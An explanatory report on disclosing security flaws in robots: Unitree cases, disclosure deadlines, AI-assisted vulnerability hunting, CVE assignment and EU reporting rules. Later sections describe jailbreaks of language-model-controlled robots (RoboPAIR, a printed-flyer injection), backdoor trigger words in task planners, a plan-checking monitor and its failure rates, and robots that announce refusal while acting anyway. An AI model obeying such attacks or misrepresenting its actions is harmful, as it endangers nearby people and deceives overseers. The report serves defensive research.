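In July, Unitree added the missing ownership check, which protected every G1 at once without owners having to install anything. When Laflamme published on 27 August, the Bluetooth attack worked only if the attacker's account was linked to the robot or the attacker already had its key, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The flaw reachable from the robot's own network had no confirmed fix. On 1 September, Unitree released new firmware that reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme has not tested it. If he knew the release was close, he could have waited five more days to publish.

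Accounts of the bounty differ. Paganini quotes Laflamme's write-up, which records $5,000 paid on 6 August ($4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the other flaw). In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. gave the total as $6,700. That article also mentions the September firmware, so it must draw on newer information than the August write-up, and the extra $1,700 could be a later payment. The $5,000 figure is better documented because it has a date and a breakdown.

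Unitree's conduct clearly improved, but it is hard to say why. UniPwn's publicity is one likely cause, and Laflamme linked the company's efforts to it. Unitree was also planning to go public at a valuation of about $7 billion, so bad security news could cost it money. But some changes began before UniPwn came out. Unitree had advertised for security staff around June 2025 and promised the portal in July. Laflamme's approach may also have helped, since he asked for the right channel and quickly sent a demonstration video.

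Darknavy's experience also suggests that Unitree has become more responsive to testers. Darknavy contacted Unitree after a 2022 hacking contest and got no response, according to a passage that Makris and Finisterre quote. By December 2025, Unitree was answering Darknavy's questions about the G1. According to the Chaos Computer Club's programme, Darknavy's talk that month also covered a cloud flaw that let attackers take over any G1 connected to the internet.

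Robots can remain insecure even when their maker handles reports better. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical Go2 vulnerability, published on 24 October 2026, with a score of 9.4 and no fixed version.

### How long should a deadline be?

Alias Robotics runs the Robot Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of weaknesses in robots. The company models its disclosure deadline on that of Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team. Details become public after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a fix. A vendor with a patch scheduled within two weeks after the deadline can have the extra time. If attackers are already using the weakness, the vendor gets seven days.

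Alias Robotics criticised the disclosure policy of ROS 2, open-source software that many robots run on, for having no deadline. The criticism is fair, because without a deadline a report can go unaddressed indefinitely. But a deadline is harder to set for shared software than for a single robot. After the ROS 2 developers repair their code, every robot maker that uses it has to test the repair and distribute it. A policy could set one date for the repair and a later one for publishing the technical details.

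A strict 90-day disclosure deadline would have had mixed results at Unitree. For UniPwn, it would have expired on 12 August 2025, and nothing suggests that waiting until September helped anyone. For the Go2, it would have expired on 27 January 2026, four weeks before the patch, so even the two-week extension would have been too short. Unitree might have worked faster if it had faced that deadline.

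It may seem obvious that a flaw that can injure people needs a shorter deadline. A simple model shows why it isn't. Suppose publication makes an attack on an unprotected robot *k* times as likely per day, and a share *s* of owners protect themselves once they know. Publishing before the fix reduces the expected number of victims only if

k(1 − s) < 1

If publication makes attacks ten times as likely, more than 90% of owners have to act for it to be worthwhile. If a warning without technical details only doubles the risk, just over half have to act. A more severe injury makes the decision more important but doesn't change these thresholds, because it multiplies the harm equally with or without publication.

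Whether owners can act on a warning matters more. The wearer of a faulty exoskeleton can take it off, so an early warning could prevent most of the harm. A hospital that depends on its delivery robots may be unable to stop using them at short notice. The model also leaves out the best argument for deadlines, which is that vendors work faster when they know the tester won't wait forever.

If a robot vendor ignores a report about a dangerous flaw for a few weeks, it therefore makes sense for the tester to warn owners then and publish the technical details after about 120 days. The limit should be shorter for cloud services than for firmware, perhaps 45 days, because the vendor can repair them without changing anything on the robots. Unitree needed about two months for the G1's ownership check, while SharkNinja fixed its cloud within a week of bad publicity.

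A tester may need to extend the deadline if the vendor is making visible progress, such as by sharing a test version of the fix. A general promise to improve security is not reason enough to extend it. Unitree's message of 20 July 2025 referred to "quarters or years" and contained nothing the UniPwn researchers could check.

### Thirty-eight vulnerabilities in seven hours

Deadlines are workable only if a vendor can keep up with its reports, and AI tools may make that harder. In March 2026 Alias Robotics published a second study under the title *Cybersecurity AI*, this one on three consumer robots, with Laflamme and Ruikai among the co-authors. The team used CAI, the company's open-source AI agent for security testing. They gave it only the name of each product, and it looked for ways to break in while a human operator supervised.

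| Robot | Vulnerabilities | Most serious consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | One set of credentials gave access to 267 connected robots |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton | 12 | Anyone in Bluetooth range could connect and send commands, and the available commands included motor control |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | A nearby attacker might switch off the suction while the robot was on a window |

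The team rated 30 of the 38 vulnerabilities high or critical. The work took about seven hours in total, and three agents working in parallel could have finished in about three hours. The team estimates that human experts would have needed 33 hours, which would make the AI-assisted work almost five times as fast.

The AI agent's fivefold speed advantage is a rough estimate, because the times are approximate and the team acknowledges that they are not controlled measurements. In the only human test the study reports for comparison, an independent team took about five hours on the Hypershell and got similar results. If each of the three robots took five hours, the human total would be 15 hours, and the AI agent would be only about twice as fast. The human total could be higher, since the Hypershell may have been unusually easy and five hours of work by a team is more labor than five hours by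 one person.

The number 38 also needs some care. The team scored the severity itself and did not confirm two of the Hypershell flaws with a working attack. It could not reproduce one of the window cleaner's flaws, a leak of another company's product data from a shared cloud platform, which it saw only once. Many of the others share a cause. For example, the window cleaner accepted 16 different commands without a login, and one proper login check would block them all.

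Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because it benefits if robot makers believe that AI attacks have made their present defences obsolete. It makes CAI and the Robot Immune System, a defence product that the study proposes to develop further. A European grant for that product partly funded the research. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and a robot that obeys any phone nearby is a real problem regardless of who reports it.

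Some of the team's methods were also questionable. Its script downloaded the 20 latest messages from a Hypershell support mailbox, when one would have proved that the password worked. The team writes that it has withheld specific exploitation details until patches are available, yet the paper prints server addresses, a default administrator login and parts of the robots' command formats, all of which would be useful to an attacker.

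The study's warning about report volume is more convincing than its speed comparison. If an engineer needed four hours to reproduce and assess each report, the 38 reports would take 152 hours, or 19 working days, before anyone started on a fix. A single day of outside testing could give a small robot company about a month's work. Newer AI models are increasing the workload elsewhere too. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic showed its Claude models finding more than a hundred new bugs in one part of the Linux operating system, and that the maintainers were still patching them.

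Testers can reduce this burden by sorting their findings before they send them. One report on a missing login check that lists the 16 affected commands is much more useful than 16 reports. Flaws that could injure someone should come first, and anything the AI tool suggested but nobody confirmed should go in a separate list at the end.

AI also complicates the choice of deadline. An attacker is more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo, which is a reason to publish sooner, but AI also makes published information more dangerous. The study cites research in which AI systems rebuilt working attacks from published CVE entries for an average of $2.77 each. At that price, withholding the exploit code gives owners little extra time, so it is safest to wait for a fix before publishing a detailed description.

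### Is a CVE identifier worth requesting?

The *Cybersecurity AI* team decided not to request CVE identifiers for any of the 38 vulnerabilities. It argues that the CVE system mainly gives researchers credentials and does little to get products fixed. As evidence, it cites a 2024 backlog at the National Vulnerability Database, which left 93.4% of new entries unanalysed for months, and the CVE Program's near loss of funding in April 2025.

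In the robot vulnerability database launched on 2 December 2026, only 127 of the 255 robot-specific records (50%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. A public record evidently does not force a robot maker to act. Records can also mislead. OffSeq's page on the October Go2 flaw includes an AI-generated suggestion to install version 1.1.11.5 as the official fix, although the page's own table lists no fixed version. An owner who followed the suggestion might wrongly believe that the robot was safe.

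But the team's evidence is mostly about delays in analysing entries, which is a separate step from assigning numbers. Laflamme's experience with the Go2 shows that numbers can be assigned quickly. He tried one numbering authority on 5 January 2026 and still had no numbers 46 days later. He then went to VulnCheck, which reserved two within hours. Weeks later, he appeared as a co-author of a study that rejects the system.

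Identifiers also have practical uses that do not depend on the vendor. UniPwn has four, three from MITRE and one from AHA!. AHA! pointed out that one of MITRE's entries had mixed up two routes into the robot that could be fixed separately. An engineer who relied on that entry might have closed one route and left the other open. The mistake would be hard to describe without separate identifiers.

The best reason to request a number is to warn buyers who have never heard of Alias Robotics. A company thinking of buying 50 Hypershell exoskeletons for its warehouse may search the public catalogue, find nothing and conclude that there are no known problems. The team is probably right that a number would not have made Hypershell cooperate, but it would have put a warning where buyers are most likely to look. With 38 findings, a reasonable compromise would be to request numbers for the main underlying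 flaws and leave the rest to a technical appendix.

### When a vendor refuses reports

The team tried to contact all three manufacturers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions", and the study quotes no answer from the other two. It treats Hypershell's reply as part of a wider pattern among East Asian manufacturers. Unitree's recent conduct is an exception, and the study's co-author Laflamme had praised it the month before. Western vendors can be slow or silent too, as SharkNinja was.

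A clear refusal is in one way better than silence for the tester, who doesn't have to wait for a reply or accept secrecy terms. The tester should still send the vendor one more short message, to a named manager if possible, that gives the planned publication date and states the danger plainly. The person who answers a support address may have refused without understanding that somebody could get hurt.

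After that, several other organisations can help, and they do different jobs:

- **Suppliers** can sometimes remove part of the danger themselves. The company that runs a robot's cloud platform could cancel exposed credentials, for example, even if the robot maker does nothing.
- **Coordinators** can approach the vendor with more authority than an individual and contact other makers whose robots share the flaw. They may also bring a timetable of their own. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report.
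- **Numbering authorities** can catalogue the weakness without persuading the vendor to fix it and, as the firmware-key case showed, without contacting the vendor at all.

A tester who wants a fix should therefore go to a coordinator first and also request an identification number for the flaw, though a coordinator cannot guarantee a fix either. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and watch its cameras without a login. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the advisory said that no solution had been reported. Owners could still restrict who joined the Wi-Fi network.

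If nobody can reach the vendor, the tester has to write a warning that is useful without a patch. For the Hypershell exoskeleton, the tester could explain that a stranger within Bluetooth range can connect to it, and advise people not to wear it on stairs or near traffic until the company adds a login. The tester should also say what nobody has demonstrated. The team found a possible error in the exoskeleton's code that might reverse a motor setting, but never confirmed it with a working attack. Presenting this as a proven danger would frighten wearers and give Hypershell an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the warning.

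## Reporting flaws in the AI model that drives the robot

When Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service, it closed one route into every G1 at once. Vendors can rarely repair an AI model so cleanly. If a ward robot obeys a visitor's request to park across a fire exit three times in ten, an engineer who tries the same request twice has about an even chance (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) of seeing two refusals and closing the report.

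Cattell and colleagues argue that ordinary disclosure suits such flaws poorly, partly because a model has no clear "exploited" state and its users expect some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from one misfiled email but a lot from a reliable way round the filter. But some failures are unacceptable even once, and a robot driving into a person is surely one of them.

The flaw may also exist in other companies' models. When two robots share defective code, their makers can use a parts list to find out that both contain it. But two separately trained models can fail in the same way without sharing any code, so the only way to find out is to test both.

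Retraining a model to fix a flaw may teach it to refuse one phrase but not a paraphrase of it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, users may not know which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce the flaw once the supplier has changed the model.

It may be unclear who should fix the flaw, because each company involved can plausibly blame the others. One company trained the model, the robot maker adapted it and connected it to the motors, and an integrator (a company that installs robots at a customer's site) may have written the local instructions.

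### RoboPAIR, 2024

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) presented RoboPAIR, the first program to automatically find jailbreaks for robots controlled by a language model. They tested three systems on seven harmful tasks each, with five trials per task. The tasks for the two physical robots included entering a keep-out zone, blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person.

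| System | Testers' access | Direct request | Simple rewording | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Dolphins driving model | Full | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal with GPT-4o | Partial | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The results are not quite comparable, because success for Dolphins meant a dangerous written plan, with no vehicle moving, while the Go2 had to carry out the action. Five successes in five trials is also weak evidence about any single task, since an attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five trials about one time in twenty. But the pattern held across 21 tasks, so there is little doubt that the systems were easy to misuse.

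Before publishing, Robey and colleagues sent their findings and a draft to leading AI companies and to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree. All three manufacturers discussed the work with them, but those discussions did not settle who should fix the problem. The researchers thought that model suppliers might not want to retrain a model for one kind of robot, and that robot companies that access a model over a network might be unable to retrain it. But the robot maker was clearly responsible for removing some of the danger. The researchers got the Go2's model to switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, and Unitree could have taken that option away from the model without OpenAI's help.

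Some of the same researchers built RoboGuard in 2025. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a guardrail that fits general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and removes unsafe plans. VicOne LAB R7's *Defending the Robotic Brain* lists later attacks, including one from October 2025 in which an ordinary object such as a coffee mug triggered hidden behaviour with 97% success. It also describes BadRobot, a 2024 study in which some robots refused a dangerous order aloud while their motion controllers carried it out. A tester who records only what the robot says could therefore wrongly report that it refused the order.

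*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes methods like RoboPAIR as requiring heavy computation and significant access to the model. This is only mildly reassuring, because simple rewording worked on the Go2 robot in 34 of 35 trials, using voice commands alone.

### Printed text and a robot dog, 2026

VicOne, which sells security for cars and robots, showed that an attacker may not need to speak to the robot. Its research group, LAB R7, trained a vision-language-action model for a robot dog. The dog made a heart shape with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman, and took up a fighting pose when shown a boxer. At the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan, researchers put a flyer with printed words about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog threw a punch instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*.

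This shows that printed words can change a robot's action, but not how often. iThome doesn't report the number of trials, and the lab chose the model, the pictures and the text. VicOne also has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious.

LAB R7 attacked a model it had trained itself, so it had no flaw in a customer-facing product to report. It would have something to report if the weakness came from an underlying open-source model, because other robots might use the same one. A useful report would include that model's name and whether the original version fails too.

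### Hidden trigger words, 2025 and 2026

In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University studied robots sabotaged before delivery. They worked on task planners, which turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. A sabotaged planner behaves normally until a request contains a secret trigger word, then produces a harmful plan.

The team tested seven openly available language models with two triggers each. The triggers worked 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the planners behaved correctly in at least 99.4% of cases. In a laboratory demonstration, a robot arm applied a toy knife to a toy hand.

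Ordinary acceptance tests would almost certainly miss this kind of trigger. Testing with random words might work better, because in a version with ten triggers, words that were not triggers still set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. If that rate held for every random word, a tester who tried about 120 words would have a 95% chance of seeing the plan at least once. A better-made trigger could defeat this method, so buyers also need to know who supplied the training data and who adapted the model.

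A report of such an attack could also go to the wrong company. The sabotage was in a small set of parameters added to adapt the model to a task, and the main model was unchanged. The main model's supplier would find nothing wrong when testing it and could honestly reject the report. In this case, the researchers had sabotaged the planners themselves, so no vendor had a defective product to repair.

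Some of the same researchers proposed a defence, PROTEA, in which a second language model checks the robot's plan one step at a time, ignores irrelevant objects and records how the room has changed. This should help it notice that a cup now used for coffee held bleach several steps earlier. Altaweel and colleagues started with 750 harmless household plans, created dangerous versions by inserting 91 harmful behaviours, and compared six language models as judges.

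When the judges simply read the whole plan at once, at least 90% of their alarms were correct, but the weakest judge caught only 51% of the harmful plans. PROTEA helped the three weaker judges catch more. It made the three stronger ones worse, mostly by causing false alarms:

| Judge | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA |
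|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |

The stronger judges flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin. In a warehouse, staff would soon learn to override a system whose alarms are wrong almost a third of the time. The team ran each plan only once per judge and method, so the results don't show how often a judge would give a different verdict on the same plan. All six judges are now old. Current models would probably do better, but a vendor should measure this before telling a tester that a judge has fixed the flaw.

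### Three proposals for reporting

Cattell and colleagues' Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is meant to settle in advance what counts as a flaw. The vendor publishes an extended model card, which describes the model's purpose and limits. Testers report behaviour outside those limits, and an automated process helps verify it. If people commonly use the model in a way the vendor did not foresee, the scope can expand to cover that use. An independent panel decides disputes.

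The panel matters because both sides can misuse statistics. A tester can collect a few alarming failures from a system that works well, and a vendor can dismiss a real pattern as normal error while withholding the data that would prove it. The weak point is the model card, because testers have few grounds for reporting a flaw if the vendor promises little in it. For a robot, the card should at least state which people may give it orders and which areas it must never enter. Organisers tried the approach at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, where participants received model cards and a panel handled disputes.

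*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators submit standard flaw reports, that AI developers run disclosure programmes that coordinate the handling of flaws affecting many models, and that developers protect evaluators with safe harbours. The safe harbour recommendation builds on the 2024 proposal for legal and technical protection. Longpre and Appel add that a report about a model's output should say how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to send reports to everyone affected, including data providers, model developers and app makers, and to set the delay before publication.

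FLARE-AI, from June 2026, is a working version of the reporting form. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Their own form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to specialist authorities. The other answers determine which questions appear next.

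The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required:

- an identifier for the reporter, who can remain anonymous
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measurements, evidence files and plans for publication. Robot testers should always fill in the first two.

A reporter can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI deliver it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. It keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

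Whether it improves reporting is still unknown. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found. The sessions exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. The team did not measure whether people report more flaws or vendors respond faster.

None of the 32 organisations was a robot maker, and the form has no category for a robot's speed, load or surroundings. The team also left for later work any flaws that spread through fine-tuning or a connection to another company's model. Many robots depend on such fine-tuning or connections, so the tester still has to work out who needs the report.

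### Will a numbering authority accept it?

VicOne's chief executive told iThome that the model layer of robots has no CVE tracking system. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE identifiers for machine-learning flaws. One involved running code through a language model, much like an ordinary software vulnerability.

VicOne can help fill that gap because its LAB R7 is a numbering authority. LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers AI systems that directly influence physical behaviour, including their "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic". It also covers robot software and hardware, and simulators whose results affect real safety decisions. It excludes ordinary office software, generic chips, end-of-life products and "non-robotics cloud services". That last exclusion might apply to a general-purpose language model running on its supplier's servers, even when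 it controls a robot.

LAB R7 asks for a detailed description of the flaw and a proof of concept. It reproduces the problem, reserves an identifier, works with the vendor on a fix, and then publishes on an agreed timetable rather than after a fixed number of days. Reserving the identifier before the fix helps when several companies need to discuss the same flaw.

Alias Robotics, another numbering authority, verifies that outside reports are reliable and reproducible before it publishes them (Gil-Uriarte, 2021, *Our CVE Story*). For a model flaw, "reproducible" has to mean that the phrase or other input works at a similar rate over many trials. An authority that expects the same result every time would reject a report of a phrase that gets a robot to enter a forbidden area 40% of the time, even though that robot is plainly dangerous.

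The general CVE rules still require damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A tester has the best chance of getting a CVE identifier by showing that the flaw lets someone override a restriction they have no authority to change. If a robot enters a restricted area because it misread the floor markings, with no attacker involved, the flaw is probably a safety defect that doesn't qualify for an identifier.

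### Severity when the machine can move

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues argued in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018) that classic scores such as CVSS could not capture how serious a robot vulnerability is. They proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which also considers safety, effects on other components, and circumstances such as the time since disclosure. CVSS has since added safety metrics, but these do not change the published Base score.

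The Base score can badly understate the severity of a model flaw. The score is 0 if the scorer enters no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A robot that drives into a forbidden area has leaked no data, altered no files and kept working, so a scorer who reads those terms literally could give a 0 to a flaw that might kill someone. Another scorer could treat the loss of control over the robot's movement as a serious loss of integrity and give the flaw a high score. The second reading is better, and the tester should argue for it in the report.

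Even a sensible Base score misses the machine's size. Kinetic energy is

E = ½mv²

where m is mass and v is speed. A 500-kilogram warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second carries 1,000 joules. A 4-kilogram vacuum cleaner at 0.3 metres per second carries less than a fifth of a joule. If both use the same model and obey the same phrase, they could get the same Base score. The report should therefore state the robot's mass, speed and stopping distance next to the score, and say whether people work nearby.

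### A warehouse robot that ignores an exclusion zone

Suppose a warehouse lets a tester examine one of its transport robots. The tester finds that a certain spoken phrase makes the robot drive into an exclusion zone where people pack boxes. The robot maker licenses the AI model from another company, and an integrator wrote the instructions that describe the zone.

The tester moves the trials to an empty area, marks out a similar zone and puts a dummy inside it. The report then contains evidence like this (the figures are invented):

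| Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model, robot software and site instructions, with test dates and updates blocked |
| With the phrase | Robot entered the zone in 40 of 100 trials |
| With an ordinary phrase of similar length | 0 of 100 |
| With ten rewordings, ten trials each | 22 of 100 |
| Physical set-up | Mass, load, speed, lighting, background noise, distance of the speaker, how the zone was marked |
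| Logs | Words the robot recognised, motion the model proposed, command sent to the motors |
| Safety scanner | On throughout, and stopped the robot before the dummy in 38 of the 40 entries |

With 40 entries in 100 trials, the true rate is probably between 31% and 50%. If a failure never appears in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the robot probably enters the zone in fewer than about 3% of trials with the ordinary phrase. At five minutes each, the 300 trials take just over three working days. The two collisions with the dummy matter most because they show that the scanner does not fully protect people.

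Next, the tester tries to locate the cause. If the supplier's unmodified model also proposes entering the zone when given the same instruction and images, the flaw is in the supplier's model. If only the robot maker's adapted version does so, the fault probably arose during adaptation. If the behaviour disappears when the site instructions change, the integrator can help. In every case, the robot maker needs to fix the robot, because it let a model's suggestion override a safety boundary.

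The tester then informs people in this order:

1. **The warehouse**, immediately, so that it can stop the robot or put up a barrier.
2. **The robot maker**, the same day, with the full report. It can add a limit that the model cannot override.
3. **The model supplier**, also the same day, with the phrase, the model version and the results from the unmodified model. It does not need the warehouse's floor plan.
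4. **The integrator**, once the first tests suggest that its instructions play a part, or sooner if it uses the same instructions at other sites.
5. **A coordinator** such as CERT/CC, within about a week if other robots use the model, or immediately if the robot maker cannot be reached. The coordinator can contact competitors who would ignore a stranger.
6. **Other model suppliers**, through the coordinator, if their models also obey the phrase.
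7. **A numbering authority**, before publication, so that every advisory can carry the same identifier where one applies.

Reporting to the robot maker and the model supplier on the same day can prevent a delay in telling the supplier. Under terms like Boston Dynamics', a tester who reports to the robot maker first is not allowed to tell the supplier until the fix is complete. Before submitting anything, a tester facing such terms should get the robot maker's permission to tell the supplier. If the robot maker has promised to keep its supplier's name secret, it can forward the report itself and confirm in writing to the tester that it has done so.

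The companies should agree early about what will count as fixed. If the supplier trains the model to refuse the exact phrase, the ten rewordings may still work. The tester can hold back some rewordings for the final check. Even zero entries in 100 new trials would only put the rate below about 3%.

A limit outside the model is much easier to verify. Robey and colleagues also call for physical safety filters that place hard constraints on a robot's actions. If an independent controller cuts the motors at the boundary regardless of the model's output, the phrase can still fool the model, but it won't put the packers in danger. Once the robots in service have that limit, the embargo can end even if the supplier is still retraining its model.

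### Should testers publish the phrase?

Robey and colleagues published working prompts. They argued that the robots of 2024 lacked the reasoning to do harm without specific prompting, and that attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access. They also pointed out that defences for chatbots had improved because researchers could study public jailbreaks.

The last argument still holds, because other researchers cannot check a claimed success rate if they do not know what the tester said to the robot, and a vendor could announce a fix that nobody else can test. The argument about access is now weaker. A visitor to a hospital or shop is already close enough to speak to a robot, and VicOne's attack needed only a flyer in front of the camera.

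A phrase is also easier to misuse than most software exploits, which usually take a computer and some patience. Anyone who has seen the phrase online can say it to a robot as a joke. Withholding it could stop many careless people, and when the robot is heavy, that is enough reason to delay publishing it. Withholding it won't stop a determined attacker, who could use an AI model to search for another phrase.

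In the meantime, the tester should give the exact phrase to the vendors, the coordinator and one independent laboratory, and the laboratory should repeat the trials. The public report can describe the method in general terms and give the trial counts, the model version and the physical set-up. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the phrase combined with a long random number, which prevents others from guessing the phrase. Revealing the phrase and the number later would prove that the tester had not changed the phrase after seeing the results.

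Publishing the trigger words from the Binghamton work carries less risk, because they affect only planners that someone has sabotaged with those words. The method for planting them is dangerous to publish, but other researchers need some of it to build a detector. The tester should not publish the warehouse phrase until the robots in service have the hard limit. If the robot maker refuses to add one, the tester should publish the warning and the evidence on the agreed date but withhold the phrase.

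## Telling authorities, operators and people near the robot

The warehouse in the last example learns about the dangerous phrase at once, because the tester found it there. Other warehouses with the same robot may not hear about it until the maker has a fix. The embargo protects them by keeping the flaw from attackers, but it also withholds information that might lead them to stop using the robot.

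Ordinary software poses the same conflict, but an operator can often repair the damage afterwards, for example by restoring deleted files from a backup or replacing stolen passwords. A robot can injure people, and no one can undo an injury, so early notice matters more for robots and a leak of that notice is more dangerous.

### Who should know before the fix

| Approach | What operators can do before the fix | Main risk | Works best when |
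|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only the vendor | Nothing, unless the vendor warns them | The vendor is slow and the robots keep running | The vendor can fix the flaw within days |
| Warn operators privately | Switch off, isolate or fence in the robot | Somebody leaks the notice | A few known organisations run the robot |
| Warn the public without technical detail | The same, and households and second-hand owners hear too | Attackers learn where to look | A fix is months away or the vendor doesn't answer |

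Private notice gives operators time to act, but each additional recipient could leak it. If each operator independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five operators, 39% with 50 and over 99% with 500. The 1% is a guess, but a maker could plausibly keep a warning secret among a dozen hospitals, though not among everyone who owns its robot vacuum.

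A leak also does less harm if the notice leaves out the details an attacker needs. A hospital has to know which robots have the flaw, what could happen to a patient, how close an attacker would have to be, and what to do today, but not which line of code is wrong. The notice should let the hospital explain the danger to nurses who work beside the robot, since they are more likely to leave it switched off if they know why.

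The vendor is usually the best party to warn operators because it has the customer list. A tester who finds a flaw in a hospital delivery robot rarely knows which hospitals own one.

A public warning could be as short as "Anyone on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to steer this robot. Put it on its own network or switch it off." This gives attackers a hint, but that risk is easier to accept when operators would otherwise run the robot for months without knowing about the flaw.

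### Warnings about hospital, police and military robots

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and linen around hospitals. The security company Cynerio was working for a hospital when it noticed unusual network traffic, which led it to five vulnerabilities in the server that controls the robots. The worst had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could have steered the robots, watched through their cameras or interfered with lifts and doors.

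Cynerio reported the flaws through CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which published an advisory on 12 April 2022, when Aethon had a fixed version. While Aethon was still working on the fix, it had firewalls changed at hospitals whose robots were reachable from the internet, so those hospitals were protected before the flaws were described publicly. Aethon could do this because it knew its customers and had a working relationship with them.

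The UniPwn researchers had no such help from Unitree, and published after 129 days without a fix. AHA! lists hostage situations and bomb disposal as reported uses of Unitree's robots. It warns that an attacker at such a scene could walk a hijacked robot towards other robots to spread the attack. Police could hardly look for an advisory during a hostage situation, so they would need to be warned before they sent a robot in.

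Makris told IEEE Spectrum that Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing a Go2, and that the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing but got no answer. Police forces and hospitals that buy robots should publish their own security contact, as vendors do, so that someone reads private warnings like this one.

Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has issued two public warnings about Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog for armed forces and security teams. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (INCIBE, 17 October 2025) describes three flaws in version 0.27.2. The worst, with a severity score of 9.2, let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot through Wi-Fi or a mobile network. Another let anyone who could reach the robot's ports plug in a device and join its internal network. The third let an attacker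 recover Wi-Fi and login credentials from the control app.

INCIBE's second advisory (2026), published on 27 July under the same title, reported three more flaws, all in version 5.5.0 of the app. One let anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi steer it through an open control page. Another let someone join a live session without the operator noticing. The third let an attacker disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control, so an operator who planned to stop a hijacked robot through the app might be unable to do so.

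Both advisories state that "no solution has been reported at this time", though Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of the flaws since publication. The CVE Program's entry for the open control page shows that INCIBE reserved the identifier 34 days before publishing, but INCIBE may have contacted the company earlier.

The advisories explain how the attacks work but don't give operators the interim measures they need. Restricting who can join the robot's Wi-Fi is not enough against the 2025 flaws, because the app contained the credentials and the ports offered another way in. An operator should also change those credentials if the robot allows it, block the ports, and keep a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the app.

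### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most connected products on the EU market, including robots. It excludes medical devices, type-approved cars and products made exclusively for defence, which have their own rules. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as a shift from mostly voluntary sharing of vulnerability information to legal duties.

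The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, over a year before the Act's full product rules take effect, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the maker's updates.

| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
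| Early warning, within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware | The countries where the product is available, if known | The same, and whether the maker suspects a crime |
| Fuller report, within 72 hours | The product, the general nature of the attack, and what users can do | The nature of the incident, a first assessment, and what users can do |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller report |

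For an exploited vulnerability, the final deadline is 14 days after the maker produces a fix. If the maker never produces one, the 14 days never start, although the authorities can ask for an interim report.

The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the report normally reaches ENISA and a national response team at the same time, and that team passes it to the other countries where the product is on sale. A robot maker with no EU base reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it reports in the importer's country, then the distributor's, then the country with the most users.

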